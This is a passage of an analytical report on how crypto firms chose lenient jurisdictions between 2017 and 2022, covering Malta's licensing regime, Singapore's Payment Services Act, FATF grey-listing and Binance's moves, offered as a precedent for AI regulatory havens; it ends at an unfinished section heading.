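# Crypto jurisdiction shopping as a precedent for AI regulatory havens

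## Why crypto firms could choose their regulator

Jurisdiction shopping is when a firm chooses its legal home by comparing the rules, supervision and taxes of different places. Cryptocurrency firms often did this between 2017 and 2022, and Malta, Singapore, the Bahamas and Dubai competed for them by writing special rules for the industry. After FTX, a large trading platform based in the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022, most of these places tightened their rules. The United States later loosened its own.

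A regulatory haven is a place that attracts foreign firms by offering lighter, faster or more accommodating regulation than they face in their main markets. The haven is the host state, and the home state is where the firm comes from or has its main operations. Many havens wrote a bespoke regime, meaning a law or licence made for one industry, instead of applying their existing financial law.

Governments have since begun to court frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The crypto years are a recent, well-documented case of states competing for a young software industry by writing rules to suit it. Which parts of that experience would recur with AI depends in large part on how easily firms can move, and crypto exchanges could move very easily.

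### What an exchange does and what it holds

A crypto exchange runs a website or app on which people buy and sell cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these platforms bring buyers and sellers together, display priced orders, execute the trades and provide data on them, according to the *Statement on Potentially Unlawful Online Platforms for Trading Digital Assets* (2018) by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Stock exchanges work in a similar way, but an ordinary investor in shares goes through a broker, and separate institutions hold the shares and settle the trade. A crypto exchange usually deals with the public directly and holds the tokens itself.

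Custody means holding assets on someone else's behalf. For crypto, this means controlling the private keys, the secret codes that authorise a transfer. A customer who deposits a bitcoin gives up that control in exchange for a balance in the exchange's database. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, in *Cyber Heist*, liken exchanges to banks in this respect, except that exchanges are not covered by the regulatory systems that govern banks. Binance, the biggest exchange, had 335 million registered users and about $162.8 billion in custody as of its 2025 annual report, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026). Most of that theft took place within about 20 minutes in late October 2026. Binance halted withdrawals and promised to cover the loss from company funds, which it can do only if its own reserves are large enough.

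Segregation protects customers against a different danger, the failure of the exchange itself, by keeping their assets apart from the firm's own. Suppose an exchange holds 1,000 bitcoins for customers and fails while owing money to lenders. If the coins are in separate wallets, with records that match them to customers and a legal title that the lenders cannot attack, the customers get their coins back. If the exchange has mixed the coins with its own or lent them out, customers see the same balance on the screen until it fails, but may then have to queue with the other creditors for whatever remains.

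It takes an inspection to tell whether a crypto exchange keeps customers' assets separate from its own. Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency (2018), inspected exchanges in early 2018 and on 8 March announced orders against seven of them for problems that included weak management of system risk and poor segregation of customer assets. Two of the seven had to suspend business. Some of the seven had already registered with the agency, so registration alone had not ensured segregation.

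### Why an exchange was easy to move

Crypto firms were not tied to one place because they ran on software and rented servers, reached customers through the internet, and had small staffs who could work from almost anywhere. An exchange where customers only swapped tokens, without dollars or yen, hardly needed a bank account. Governments usually exert control over a financial firm through its bank, so such an exchange was harder to control.

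Two Japanese notices about Binance suggest how loose a crypto firm's ties to any one country could be. In *無登録で仮想通貨交換業を行う者について（Binance）* (2018), a warning about unregistered business, the Financial Services Agency listed the firm's location as Hong Kong. In a second warning, *無登録で暗号資産交換業を行う者について（Binance Holdings Limited）* (2021), it listed the location as "unknown". The agency took its details from the internet and cautioned both times that they might be out of date, so the second entry does not prove that Binance had no office. Still, a regulator that cannot find a firm's address will struggle to inspect it. By 2026, according to The Korea Times, the firm's main operating licence came from Abu Dhabi.

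A crypto exchange could practise regulatory arbitrage by moving its legal home to a country with lighter rules while serving the same customers with the same software. The customers' own governments kept some power over the exchange, since they could block its website, threaten its managers with prosecution or forbid local banks to deal with it. The value of what a host state offered therefore depended on how the governments of large markets treated firms licensed there.

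### Four things a host state could offer

People in the industry tended to speak of "friendly" jurisdictions, which could mean at least four different things: legal certainty, quick licensing, low tax or light supervision. Legal certainty means that a firm knows which rules apply to its tokens and services, and need not fear that a court or regulator will later declare the business illegal. Quick licensing lets the firm enter the market within months. Light supervision means few inspections and few demands once the firm has its licence.

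Gibraltar offered several of these together. In January 2018 it introduced a regime for blockchain businesses that emphasised regulation, reputation and quick entry to the market, according to the World Economic Forum's *Digital Assets Regulation* (2024). Its tax law exempted income from digital asset transactions that took place outside the territory. Bermuda's Digital Asset Business Act of 2018 created separate licence classes for established firms, firms in a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial with limited permissions) and trial operations, according to Hammer's *Structural Themes in Global Digital Asset Regulation*. Bermuda levied no tax on digital assets, income or capital gains, and a company could ask the finance minister for an undertaking that it would stay exempt if new taxes came in, which provided legal certainty about tax as well as low tax.

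Yet operating in Bermuda without a licence could bring a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison, and licensees that broke the rules faced penalties of up to $10 million. These penalties were heavy on paper, but how strict the regime was in practice depended on how many inspectors the supervisor employed and what they did when they found a problem, neither of which can be learned from the act. Tax rates and definitions are visible in a statute, but the speed of licensing is visible only in the record of applications, and the quality of supervision often only after something has gone wrong.

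A jurisdiction could also offer legal certainty without a bespoke regime. Switzerland mostly applied its existing financial law, according to Hammer, and its supervisor published guidance that sorted tokens into payment, utility and asset tokens. Bespoke rules were more common, however. In a 2023 Bank for International Settlements survey of 86 jurisdictions, cited by the World Economic Forum, 48 percent were bringing forward bespoke regulation, 9 percent applied general financial regulation, and about a third had no framework and were not working on one.

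Crypto firms wanted different things from a jurisdiction. An exchange that hoped to win over banks and pension funds could benefit from a demanding supervisor, because a licence from one is evidence of good conduct. Exchanges with a shortfall in their accounts wanted a supervisor who would not check the books.

### Two predictions about competition between regulators

The theory of how governments compete for firms in this way owes much to a debate about American company law. A US company may incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and many choose Delaware. William Cary, a former SEC chairman, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that Delaware had won this business, and the fees that came with it, by loosening its law to please managers at the expense of shareholders, and that other states had loosened theirs in response, in a race to the bottom. Ralph Winter replied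 in 1977 that Cary had overlooked investors, whose choices would make competition improve the law. If Delaware's law let managers plunder a company, investors would pay less for its shares, raising capital would cost the company more, and its managers would have a reason to incorporate somewhere with better law.

Each prediction holds only under certain conditions. For a race to the bottom, firms must be able to move cheaply, and the host must gain fees, jobs or tax from their arrival. The harm from lax rules must also fall mostly on outsiders, who have no vote in the host state and whose own governments keep letting the firms in. For a race to better rules, the people who bear the risk must be able to tell good rules from bad before they commit their money, and must act on the difference. It helps a great deal if the host also stands to lose when a licensee fails.

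Retail crypto fits the pessimistic conditions fairly well. The customers mostly lived outside the small host states, and they could not see whether an exchange segregated their assets, so they had little of the information that Winter's mechanism depends on. Delaware's investors at least had a share price. Winter's argument is stronger for banks, large investors and the regulators of big markets, because they could examine a licence and refuse to accept it. Both predictions can also hold for the same place. A government may improve its definitions and statutes, which firms and their lawyers read closely, while saving money on inspectors, whom customers never meet.

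### The grey list and the banks

Host states did face one outside examiner, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). This intergovernmental body sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, and evaluates how well countries meet them. In October 2018 it extended those standards to virtual asset service providers, its term for firms that exchange, transfer or hold crypto tokens for customers. A country that has serious weaknesses but commits to an agreed plan to fix them goes on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list. A separate blacklist covers the worst cases, which in October 2026 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

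In October 2023, Bulgaria's government made the political commitment that FATF requires of grey-listed countries. By June 2026, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026), it had substantially completed its plan, which included controls on which crypto firms may enter the market, and FATF decided that an on-site visit was due. FATF removed Bulgaria from the list on 30 October 2026, three years after the commitment. Iraq joined the list in June 2026, and its plan requires it to write a legal framework for crypto firms. A state that licenses exchanges but supervises them badly can therefore risk a listing that affects its whole financial sector. The pressure will probably grow. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that FATF members agreed in October to a targeted review and faster follow-up for places with materially important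 crypto activity.

On paper, a grey listing carries no penalty. FATF does not ask for extra checks on customers from listed countries, and it disapproves of banks that cut off whole classes of client. It asks only that governments and firms consider the listing in their own risk analysis, and regulators pass that request on to the firms they supervise. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026), for example, encourages licensees to consider listed countries when they assess business relationships and transactions.

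Banks still react to an FATF listing because of their own legal duties. A bank in a small country usually reaches the dollar system through a correspondent account with a larger bank abroad. American banks that provide these accounts must assess the foreign country's anti-money-laundering controls and supervision, as The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains. A listing makes that assessment more expensive and harder to defend. The fees from a small country may not justify the extra work and expense, so the larger bank may close the account.

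The measured effects support this account. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows after listing. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, compared flows just before and just after the list's publication and estimated a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This comparison can miss part of the effect because firms that expect a listing may adjust early. Flows regained only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after removal from the list, which the paper attributes to lasting friction in correspondent banking.

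Both papers measure flows into whole countries, and neither isolates crypto firms. Grey-listing might barely affect an exchange with few bank ties, but it would hurt local importers and hotels unconnected to crypto. It puts pressure on the host government through the rest of the economy.

### What set firms moving in 2017 and 2018

China put the most pressure on crypto firms to leave. On 4 September 2017 seven agencies, including the central bank, ordered an immediate stop to initial coin offerings, in which a project raises money by selling newly created tokens. Organisers had to arrange refunds or other protections for investors, banks could not serve token fundraising, and platforms that broke the rules risked losing their websites, apps and business licences (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2017). The agencies did not intend the ban to cover issuers outside China whose offerings were not aimed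 at Chinese investors, so a firm could comply by leaving.

Exchange trading then ended within weeks. BOFIT (2017), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reported in its review for the third week of September that China's central bank had declared a complete end to trading, and that the three largest bitcoin exchanges would suspend trading in yuan by October at the latest. *Regulation of ICO in China* (Xun, Ke and Wei, 2017), dated 30 September, already described the exchanges as wound down and withdrawing from the Chinese market.

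American pressure built more slowly. In July 2017 the SEC published a report on The DAO, an investment fund run by code on a blockchain, and concluded that its tokens were securities under existing law. Enforcement actions became more frequent, as Clifford Chance's *More than a Token Risk* (2018) recounts. On 7 March 2018 SEC staff warned that a platform trading tokens that are securities must register as an exchange or qualify for an exemption. The SEC had not banned token trading, but a platform might list a hundred tokens without knowing which ones the SEC would treat as securities.

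Japan, by contrast, had required all exchanges to register from 2017, the first country to do so according to Reuters' *Japan regulator warns cryptocurrency exchange Binance over unregistered operations* (2018). The regulator became stricter after thieves took about $530 million in tokens from Coincheck, a Tokyo exchange, in January 2018. On 23 March it warned Binance for serving Japanese residents without registration and threatened criminal charges if the firm continued, though an official told Reuters that there was no particular deadline. An unnamed source in BusinessWorld's *Bitcoin slumps after Japan warns major cryptocurrency venue* said one reason for the warning was that Binance had several staff in Japan and was expanding there without permission. Those employees were one of the few things that tied the firm to the country. The same day, *Armed with crypto law, Japan fights lonely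 battle* (Sekiguchi, 2018) pointed to the wide gap between Japanese rules and those elsewhere. The gap lasted, and in June 2021 Japan warned Binance a second time for serving residents without registration.

China's ban directly caused its exchanges to leave. The evidence for the other firms is mostly timing, and they may have had several reasons to move. But the three governments' actions led firms to look for different things. An exchange shut out of China needed a place where its business was legal, while one that feared the SEC wanted a statute that defined the legal status of its tokens. A firm warned by Japanese regulators had to weigh registering in Japan against getting a licence somewhere easier. Malta, then drafting the first full set of crypto laws, hoped to attract all of them.

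## Malta writes the first full crypto regime, 2017 to 2021

Joseph Muscat, Malta's prime minister until January 2020, wanted to turn the country into "the Blockchain Island", a base for companies that used blockchains, the shared databases on which cryptocurrencies run. His government wrote three laws, all in force by 1 November 2018, according to Chambers' *The responsibilities of the Virtual Financial Assets Agent*. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority Act created an agency to certify technology, and the Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act covered the technology it could certify. The *Virtual Financial Assets Act* (2018) gave the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), the country's only financial regulator, authority over sales of new tokens to the public and over businesses that trade, hold or manage tokens for customers.

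An exchange therefore needed an MFSA licence, regardless of the innovation agency's view of its software. The MFSA claims to have been the first regulator in Europe with such a framework (MFSA, 2020). Gibraltar's rules for blockchain businesses were ten months older, but Malta's covered tokens in far more detail.

### How a firm obtained a licence

A firm first had to classify the tokens it dealt in, using a test that the MFSA published. Existing financial law applied to tokens that were electronic money or financial instruments such as shares. "Virtual tokens", which could be used only to buy goods or services on the issuing platform or a small network of platforms, fell outside the new licensing rules. All other tokens were virtual financial assets, and firms needed the new licence to deal in them.

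Suppose a company sells a token that pays for storage space on its own network. As long as holders can use it only for that, it counts as a virtual token. Once they can convert it into bitcoin, it becomes a virtual financial asset, because the act puts a convertible token in the same class as whatever it converts into.

A firm that feared the SEC could find in these definitions some of the certainty it lacked in America. But the firm ran the test itself and bore the burden of proving the result, and the MFSA could overrule it by written notice, subject to appeal to a tribunal.

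Next the firm had to appoint a VFA agent, usually a lawyer, accountant, auditor or corporate services company registered with the MFSA. Only an agent could submit an application, and the agent had to assess whether the applicant was fit to hold a licence. CSB Group, a Maltese corporate services firm, reports that the MFSA regarded agents as the primary line of defence in vetting. Agents had mixed incentives. An agent that gave the regulator false information risked a fine of up to €500,000 and six months in prison. But the applicant chose the agent, and although the act barred agents from being the applicant's employees, it let their colleagues sell legal advice or accounting to the applicant.

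The MFSA then made its own checks of the business plan, the source of the founders' money and every shareholder with 10 percent or more, and interviewed the officer responsible for preventing money laundering, according to the MFSA's *The Nature and Art of Financial Supervision Volume VIII Virtual Financial Assets* (2023). The act required it to consider investor protection and Malta's reputation, but also the promotion of innovation, competition and choice.

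The fees were modest. A licence cost at least €6,000, and annual costs were likely to exceed €5,500, according to *Islands unchained* (Biedermann and Moncada, 2024), a University of Malta article that defends the regime. Criminal penalties were much heavier, at up to €10 million or three times the profit from the offence, and six years in prison. A licence did not give a firm access to the rest of the EU, because each country's own laws still applied there.

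### A year's grace

Firms already operating when the act came into force had twelve months to apply for a licence. If they notified the MFSA, they could keep operating without one during that time and until the MFSA decided on their application. The regulator asked them to comply with the new rules on a best-effort basis. An exchange could therefore tell customers for a year that it operated under Malta's crypto law before anyone had checked whether it met the law's conditions.

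The Shift News (2023), a Maltese news site, argues that firms in the transition were essentially exempt from licensing and even from money-laundering law, and that this largely explains why so many big companies came. It is right about licensing, but the claim about money laundering is less clear. The Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit (FIAU), Malta's money-laundering supervisor, noted in its *Implementing Procedures Part II* (2020) that its rules were not limited to firms with an MFSA authorisation.

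But the unit did not issue its procedures for crypto firms until 3 February 2020, three months after the transition had ended. The National Coordinating Committee on Combating Money Laundering and Funding of Terrorism's *Action Plan on addressing the Risks emanating from the Sectoral Risk Assessment* (2020) dates from the same month. Exchanges may well have had duties from the start, but they had no detailed instructions for their industry during the year when most of them were in Malta.

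### Binance's Maltese address

Changpeng Zhao, the chief executive of Binance, flew to Malta in late March 2018, the month Japan first warned his exchange. Reuters later reconstructed what followed from interviews and confidential correspondence. Silvio Schembri, Muscat's crypto policy adviser, gave Zhao a presentation about the planned licence. The next day Binance announced that it would hire up to 200 people once parliament passed the act, and Muscat welcomed the firm on Twitter, calling Malta "global trailblazers". Nobody in Malta had yet examined Binance, and there was not yet a law under which the MFSA could do so.

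In October 2018 Zhao told Muscat that Malta would be Binance's global base, and the firm notified the MFSA through an agent that it intended to seek a licence. The notice committed Binance to very little, but the firm put its terms of use under Maltese law and gave a Maltese address when it set up companies in other countries. Volunteers who promoted the exchange told customers in a dozen countries that its main office was in Malta. One assured a Kazakh chat group with thousands of members that this meant no one could close their accounts.

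A year later, just before the transition ended, Binance told the Maltese authorities that it would not apply after all. Four people with direct knowledge of the decision told Reuters that the licence's requirements had deterred Zhao. Binance would have had to hand over all its transaction and accounting records, and it could not have offered trading in assets whose holders it could not identify. Binance kept the reference to Maltese law in its terms of use until early 2020.

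After a news report called Binance "Malta-based", MFSA's *Public Statement* (21 February 2020) said that Binance had no authorisation to operate in crypto and was not subject to the regulator's oversight. The firm had two small companies on the island. Jonathan Galea, a crypto adviser, told MaltaToday (*‘Premature’ for minister to pin greylisting on crypto, expert says*) that their revenue for 2018 and 2019 was about €600,000, or some 0.03 percent of the group's. Binance had therefore used Malta's name to reassure customers for more than a year while Malta supervised almost none of its business.

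### From 180 notifications to 11 licences

On 23 April 2020 the MFSA published a warning about unlicensed companies (MFSA 2020). It named 57 firms that had used the transition and had since neither started an application nor declared that they had stopped. MaltaToday's *Malta's cryptocurrency flop* compared them with the 26 firms that had started an application. About 70 percent of those 83 firms had therefore not applied, and the MFSA had not licensed any of them. The 57 included Palladium Exchange, and Muscat had attended the launch of its €150 million token offering at the Malta Stock Exchange.

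The 83 were only the firms still on record at the end. According to the regulator's fuller 2023 review, the 57 were what remained of a much larger group.

| Date | Status of the firms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Notified the MFSA that they would use the transition | 180 |
| By October 2019 | Declared that they had ceased business | 89 |
| By October 2019 | Sent a letter of intent to apply | 34 |
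| April 2020 | Had done neither and received a public warning | 57 |
| August 2021 | Held a licence | 11 |

There were 34 letters of intent but 26 applicants, which suggests that a few firms dropped out before applying. The MFSA granted its first licences in 2021, more than two years after the act came into force. At the end of 2022 only eleven firms held licences, and two had not begun operating. Even if all eleven came from the original 180, they made up 6 percent of that group.

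The figure of 180 probably overstates the size of the industry Malta lost. A notification cost little, and some of these companies may never have had many customers. Others would have closed wherever they were based because crypto prices fell during 2018.

### Why so few firms stayed

Muscat, Schembri and the MFSA all attribute the failed recruitment drive to strict standards. Muscat told Reuters that the licensing process "wasn't just a rubber stamp" and had surprised Binance. The MFSA says its standards let through only serious firms with good compliance, and it forced some applicants to withdraw because of weak governance or money laundering controls. They all had reason to prefer this explanation, since it makes the failure look like evidence of rigour.

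Still, there is good evidence for it. The four people who spoke to Reuters about Binance gave the same explanation, and 146 of the 180 firms left without sending even a letter of intent. That letter required a detailed description of the firm's structure and a legal opinion that its services fell outside traditional financial law, according to Mondaq's *MFSA Circular To VFA Service Providers 31st October Deadline*. Binance would have found the description awkward to provide, since it would not identify the company that controlled its main exchange. I think the most likely explanation is that Malta was lax for a year and then strict, and firms that had come because it was lax had no reason to stay.

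Banks may have deterred even firms that were willing to comply. Galea said that no local bank in the euro payment system would open accounts for crypto companies, for fear of losing its correspondent banks abroad. A Maltese licence could not solve that problem, because banks in larger countries decided whether to keep those relationships.

A shortage of inspectors may have caused some of the delay. More than 2,200 entities held MFSA licences at the end of 2020, and crypto exchanges were an unfamiliar and risky addition. A shortage could help explain why the regulator, with 26 applications to review, took so long to issue the first licences. It is a weaker explanation for why other firms never applied, unless they had heard how slow the process would be.

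The MFSA's later record suggests that it could supervise a small sector. It carried out nine broad inspections in the second half of 2021, soon after granting the licences, and visited every active licence holder in 2022. It is much more doubtful that it could have done the same for 180 firms, so Malta may have been lucky that most of them left.

Malta's political crisis is the other possible explanation for the licensing figures, but the dates make it a poor one. In October 2017 a car bomb killed Daphne Caruana Galizia, a journalist who had investigated corruption around Muscat's government. The murder investigation reached people close to Muscat in late November 2019, and he resigned in January 2020 after weeks of protests. Firms came to Malta after the murder, and Binance and about half of the 180 had already given up by the end of October 2019. The crisis removed the scheme's main sponsor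 and damaged Malta's standing abroad, which mattered more later.

### How far crypto caused the grey listing

In June 2021 FATF put Malta on its grey list, the first EU member state to appear there. On television the next day, finance minister Clyde Caruana partly blamed the past volume of crypto transactions and questioned whether Malta should keep regulating the sector at all, according to MaltaToday's *Cosying up to crypto presented ‘significant issues’ for FATF, Caruana says*.

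Finance Magnates' *Report Says Billions of Cryptos Were Moved in Malta amid 'Lax' Supervision* relayed a Times of Malta story that almost €60 billion in crypto had moved through the island since it became the Blockchain Island. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Maltese officials replied that this was only 2 percent of global transactions. Protos' *FATF suspicious of $70B in crypto flowing through 'blockchain island' Malta* linked FATF's concern to the one-year grace period, which it said had contributed to a sharp rise in high-risk transactions. Galea thought it highly unlikely that the amount was in the billions and pointed to Binance's tiny Maltese revenue. But the revenue of two subsidiaries is a poor guide to trading volume on exchanges that claimed a Maltese base.

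The Malta entry in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2021) does not mention crypto. FATF asked Malta to keep accurate information on who really owns companies, and to punish companies and professional gatekeepers that break the rules. The rest of the plan concerns tax crime, on which FATF wanted the financial intelligence unit to analyse more cases and help investigators more. According to The Malta Independent (2021), FATF looked at how well Malta enforced its laws, while an earlier review by Moneyval, a Council of Europe body, had looked only at whether the laws met the standard.

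Galea also pointed to Estonia, which had approved more than 1,500 crypto companies and then revoked over 1,000 of the licences because of money laundering concerns. FATF had not listed Estonia. The comparison suggests that a large and badly vetted crypto sector was not enough by itself to get a country listed, but a listing depends on a country's controls as a whole, and Estonia's may have been stronger in other areas.

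Caruana may have known what FATF members discussed in private, so his account deserves some weight. But he also had an obvious interest in blaming a project of the previous prime minister, and Galea had an interest in defending his clients' industry. Biedermann and Moncada tie the listing to a corruption case involving high-ranking politicians, though FATF's entry does not mention that either. Crypto probably added to existing scepticism about Malta, but Malta would still have had to complete the whole action plan even if every exchange had left the island in 2021.

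Malta completed the plan quickly, and FATF took it off the grey list in June 2022, after a year. Reuters' *Global dirty money watchdog removes Malta from its grey list* again described the requirements as covering tax evasion, company ownership and data sharing.

### Did the EU copy Malta?

The Maltese regime can also be seen more favourably, as a trial that benefited others. A small state can pass a law quickly, and larger ones can watch how it works and adopt the parts that succeed. Malta's parliament unanimously approved its crypto act in 2018. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide crypto law in 2020, and it entered into force in June 2023 as the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA).

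Biedermann and Moncada object to descriptions of Malta in the literature as a "blockchain haven" or an example of a race to the bottom. They argue that Malta persuaded an industry that had avoided regulation to accept monitoring in return for a licence, and that charging fees for this is legitimate. They also argue that the Maltese act complied with EU anti-money-laundering directives and that the Commission's proposal adopted its principles.

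They used a computer to count words in the Maltese act, three EU money-laundering directives and the Commission's proposal, derived keywords from the counts, and then coded 458 passages. They found that the Maltese act and the Commission's proposal both require token issuers to publish a white paper, a document describing the token and the project behind it, and that both put a financial regulator in charge of oversight. They acknowledge that the coding was partly subjective, which makes it harder to repeat, and that it may not reliably show whether a given company in Malta obeyed the rules. Few critics of the licensing scheme doubted that Malta had a statute, so the uncertainty about compliance is a serious gap in a defence of the scheme.

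The resemblance between the two laws does not prove that one came from the other. Mondaq's *Maltese Parliament approves updates to the VFA Act ahead of MiCA* notes that both drew on an existing EU directive on markets in financial instruments, so they would have looked alike even if the EU's drafters had never read Malta's law. White papers were also already common in the industry. Binance used one to raise money in 2017, before Malta had a crypto law.

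The VFA agent, the feature most particular to Malta's regime, does not appear in MiCA, and in 2024 the Maltese parliament removed the requirement to appoint one. But the MFSA reports that it contributed its supervisory experience to the discussions on MiCA from beginning to end. This is a more direct route of influence than shared vocabulary, although the MFSA is describing its own role and does not identify any provision that changed as a result.

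Timing also limits the claim, because the MFSA had not yet licensed an exchange when the Commission published its proposal in 2020. Officials in Brussels could study how Malta had defined tokens and what went wrong in the transition, but they had no record of how licensed firms behaved under supervision. Biedermann and Moncada themselves call for empirical research on how the act has worked in practice.

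## Singapore admits firms but licenses few, 2019 to 2022

Singapore regulated crypto firms under a general payments law, the Payment Services Act 2019, rather than a separate statute like Malta's. The Act came into force on 28 January 2020 and let a firm carry on several kinds of payment business with one licence. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and main financial regulator, decided which firms got a licence.

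### What the licence covered

According to HSF Kramer's *Are you ready to be licensed* (2019), Singapore's Payment Services Act required a licence for two crypto services: buying or selling "digital payment tokens", the act's term for cryptocurrencies, and running an exchange for them. Blockhead's *MAS Response to Parliamentary Questions Shows Limitations of Payment Services Act* (2022) pointed out that many crypto firms in Singapore did neither and so needed no licence. A company that only issued a token, for example, fell outside the act.

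MAS supervised token firms for money laundering, terrorist financing and technology risk. It did not regulate them for financial soundness or investor protection, finance minister Lawrence Wong told Parliament in a reply published as *Bankruptcy of Cryptocurrency Trading Platform FTX and Impact on Singapore Financial Markets* (Ministry of Finance, 2022). In late 2022, a rule requiring exchanges to segregate customers' tokens was still a proposal. MAS's *Response to Feedback Received on Proposed Amendments to the Payment Services Act* (2020) had already proposed a power to impose user protection measures on some token firms. But the 2021 amendment to the Payment Services Act was not yet in force when MAS consulted on the detailed rules in 2023, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on amendments to regulations and notices*.

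The act also left out firms that served only customers abroad. Such a firm could register in Singapore, hire staff there and advertise its address without a licence. MAS knew about this gap in 2020 and left it to a later, broader act. Ravi Menon, then head of MAS, said in his speech *Yes to Digital Asset Innovation, No to Cryptocurrency Speculation* (2022) that money-laundering rules now covered these firms. But *MAS clarifies position on regulation of digital token service providers* (Goh, 2025) reports that they did not need a licence until 30 June 2025. Until then, the arrangement met one of Cary's conditions for a race to the bottom, because Singapore could gain jobs from these firms while the customers who bore the risk lived elsewhere.

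### Trading while they waited

The *Payment Services Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) let firms already in business when it came into force carry on without a licence if they notified MAS within 30 days. They then had until July 2020 to apply. Those that applied stayed exempt until MAS approved or rejected the application, or the firm withdrew it.

This exemption had no fixed end date, so a firm could keep operating for as long as MAS took to decide on its application. Tokenize Xchange, a local exchange, relied on it until MAS rejected its application, and by August 2025 the firm owed customers an estimated S$266.3 million (about US$207 million), according to Caproasia. Its customer agreement had disclosed that it was not licensed, but customers could not have learned from this whether the firm could repay them.

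The best early count is in MAS's *Reply To Parliamentary Question On Digital Payment Token Service Provider Applicants* (July 2021). About 170 firms had applied to provide token services. Of these, 30 had withdrawn, MAS had rejected two, and none had yet been licensed. That left about 138 applications pending, but only around 90 firms were operating under the exemption. The other 48 or so were presumably newcomers, who had to stay out of the market until they had a licence. The exemption therefore favoured firms that were already operating before the rules took effect.

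MAS had issued its first three token licences by October 2021, to the payments firm Fomo Pay, the Australian exchange Independent Reserve and the brokerage arm of DBS, a local bank, according to NTU (2021). Ten months later, six firms held licences, according to MAS's *Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Licences Awarded To DPT Service Providers* (2022). That was under 4 percent of the 2021 applicants, though many others were still waiting. Meanwhile, firms kept dropping out. Nikkei counted 103 that had lost their exemption, according to B2Broker's *100 Digital Payment Token Firms in Singapore Fail to Win Licenses*. That number is hard to reconcile with the official one from July 2021, and it may include firms that notified MAS but never applied.

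The minister in charge of MAS described its licensing as "very selective", and Menon said it gave priority to applicants who managed risk well and could contribute to the local industry. He also acknowledged complaints that the process was slow and tedious, which he attributed partly to applicants who were unfamiliar with controls on illicit finance. Later figures from Fintech News Singapore support the claim of selectivity, with 37 licences granted since 2020 out of nearly 300 applications and most of the rest rejected or withdrawn. But the number of licences is a poor measure of how many crypto firms used Singapore as a base, since firms could also be there under the exemption or outside the act.

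### Binance withdraws but stays

Binance also used the exemption, through its local company, Binance Asia Services, which served customers in Singapore while MAS reviewed its application. The group's global website, Binance.com, had no licence or exemption, but it quoted prices in Singapore dollars and accepted local payment apps. MAS received several complaints about the site between January and August 2021. It then put Binance.com on its Investor Alert List, which warns about firms that the public may wrongly think MAS regulates, and referred the case to the police, according to MAS's *Statement To Address Misconceptions In The Wake Of Collapse Of FTX* (2022). Binance responded by blocking Singapore internet addresses and removing its app from local app stores.

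Binance Asia Services later withdrew its application. MAS confirmed the withdrawal in November 2022 without giving a date, but it must have happened after July 2021, when Forkast still listed the company among the exempt firms. As in Malta, the group kept a local presence without obtaining a licence, and it continued activities that didn't need one, such as corporate functions and blockchain technology services. MAS had at least forced it to stop soliciting local customers.

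### Four failures with Singapore links

Terraform Labs, a company registered in Singapore, created TerraUSD, a stablecoin, or token designed to hold a fixed value, in this case one US dollar. TerraUSD relied on a second token called Luna. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, so holders who doubted TerraUSD could sell out of it as long as Luna kept its value. In May 2022, too many holders made the exchange at once. The new supply caused Luna's price, which had once been above US$100, to collapse, and both tokens became almost worthless.

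MAS did not supervise Terraform. Wong told Parliament two years later that the company's activities had not required a licence, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Lawrence Wong Addresses Regulatory Actions Following Terraform Labs Collapse* (2024). Holders of the two tokens around the world bore the losses. When an MP asked how exposed Singaporeans had been, the government had no data on the public's holdings but said the banks' exposure was insignificant, FST Media reported.

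Three Arrows Capital, a crypto hedge fund, is a harder case for MAS because MAS had registered it in 2013. The registration let it manage up to S$250 million for no more than 30 qualified investors, according to Hubbis' *MAS Reprimands Three Arrows Capital for Providing False Information*. These limits kept the general public out of the fund but did little to protect its lenders. Three Arrows exceeded the S$250 million limit from July to September 2020 and again from November 2020 to August 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Regulator Reprimands Three Arrows Over Disclosures*. In September 2021 it moved the management of its fund to a company in the British Virgin Islands, and it falsely told MAS that the two companies were unrelated, according to International Business Times.

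MAS publicly reprimanded Three Arrows on 30 June 2022, ten months after the fund's last breach of the asset limit had ended. The fund was already facing liquidation. Its lenders lost the most visible sums. Voyager Digital, a crypto company listed in Toronto, had lent it 15,250 bitcoins and US$350 million in a dollar stablecoin, and had served a notice of default that week (FX News Group's *Monetary Authority of Singapore reprimands Three Arrows Capital*). An earlier reprimand might have made lenders more careful, but it would not have revealed how much Three Arrows had borrowed.

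Hodlnaut, a crypto lender, took deposits of tokens and paid interest on them. MAS had given it in-principle approval for a token licence, which meant that MAS was prepared to license it if it met the remaining conditions. In August 2022 Hodlnaut stopped customers from withdrawing their tokens. MAS had no rules to protect depositors' money, and they bore the loss. Asked about Hodlnaut, an MAS spokesperson repeated that the law did not protect customers' money, according to The Edge Singapore.

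Vauld, another lender, had also halted withdrawals that summer, while its application for a licence to offer token services in Singapore was still pending. It had neither a licence nor the exemption, according to Menon's *Remarks at the MAS Annual Report 2021/2022 Media Conference* (2022). MAS was therefore not supervising the firm's existing business while it reviewed the application.

### Temasek's stake in FTX

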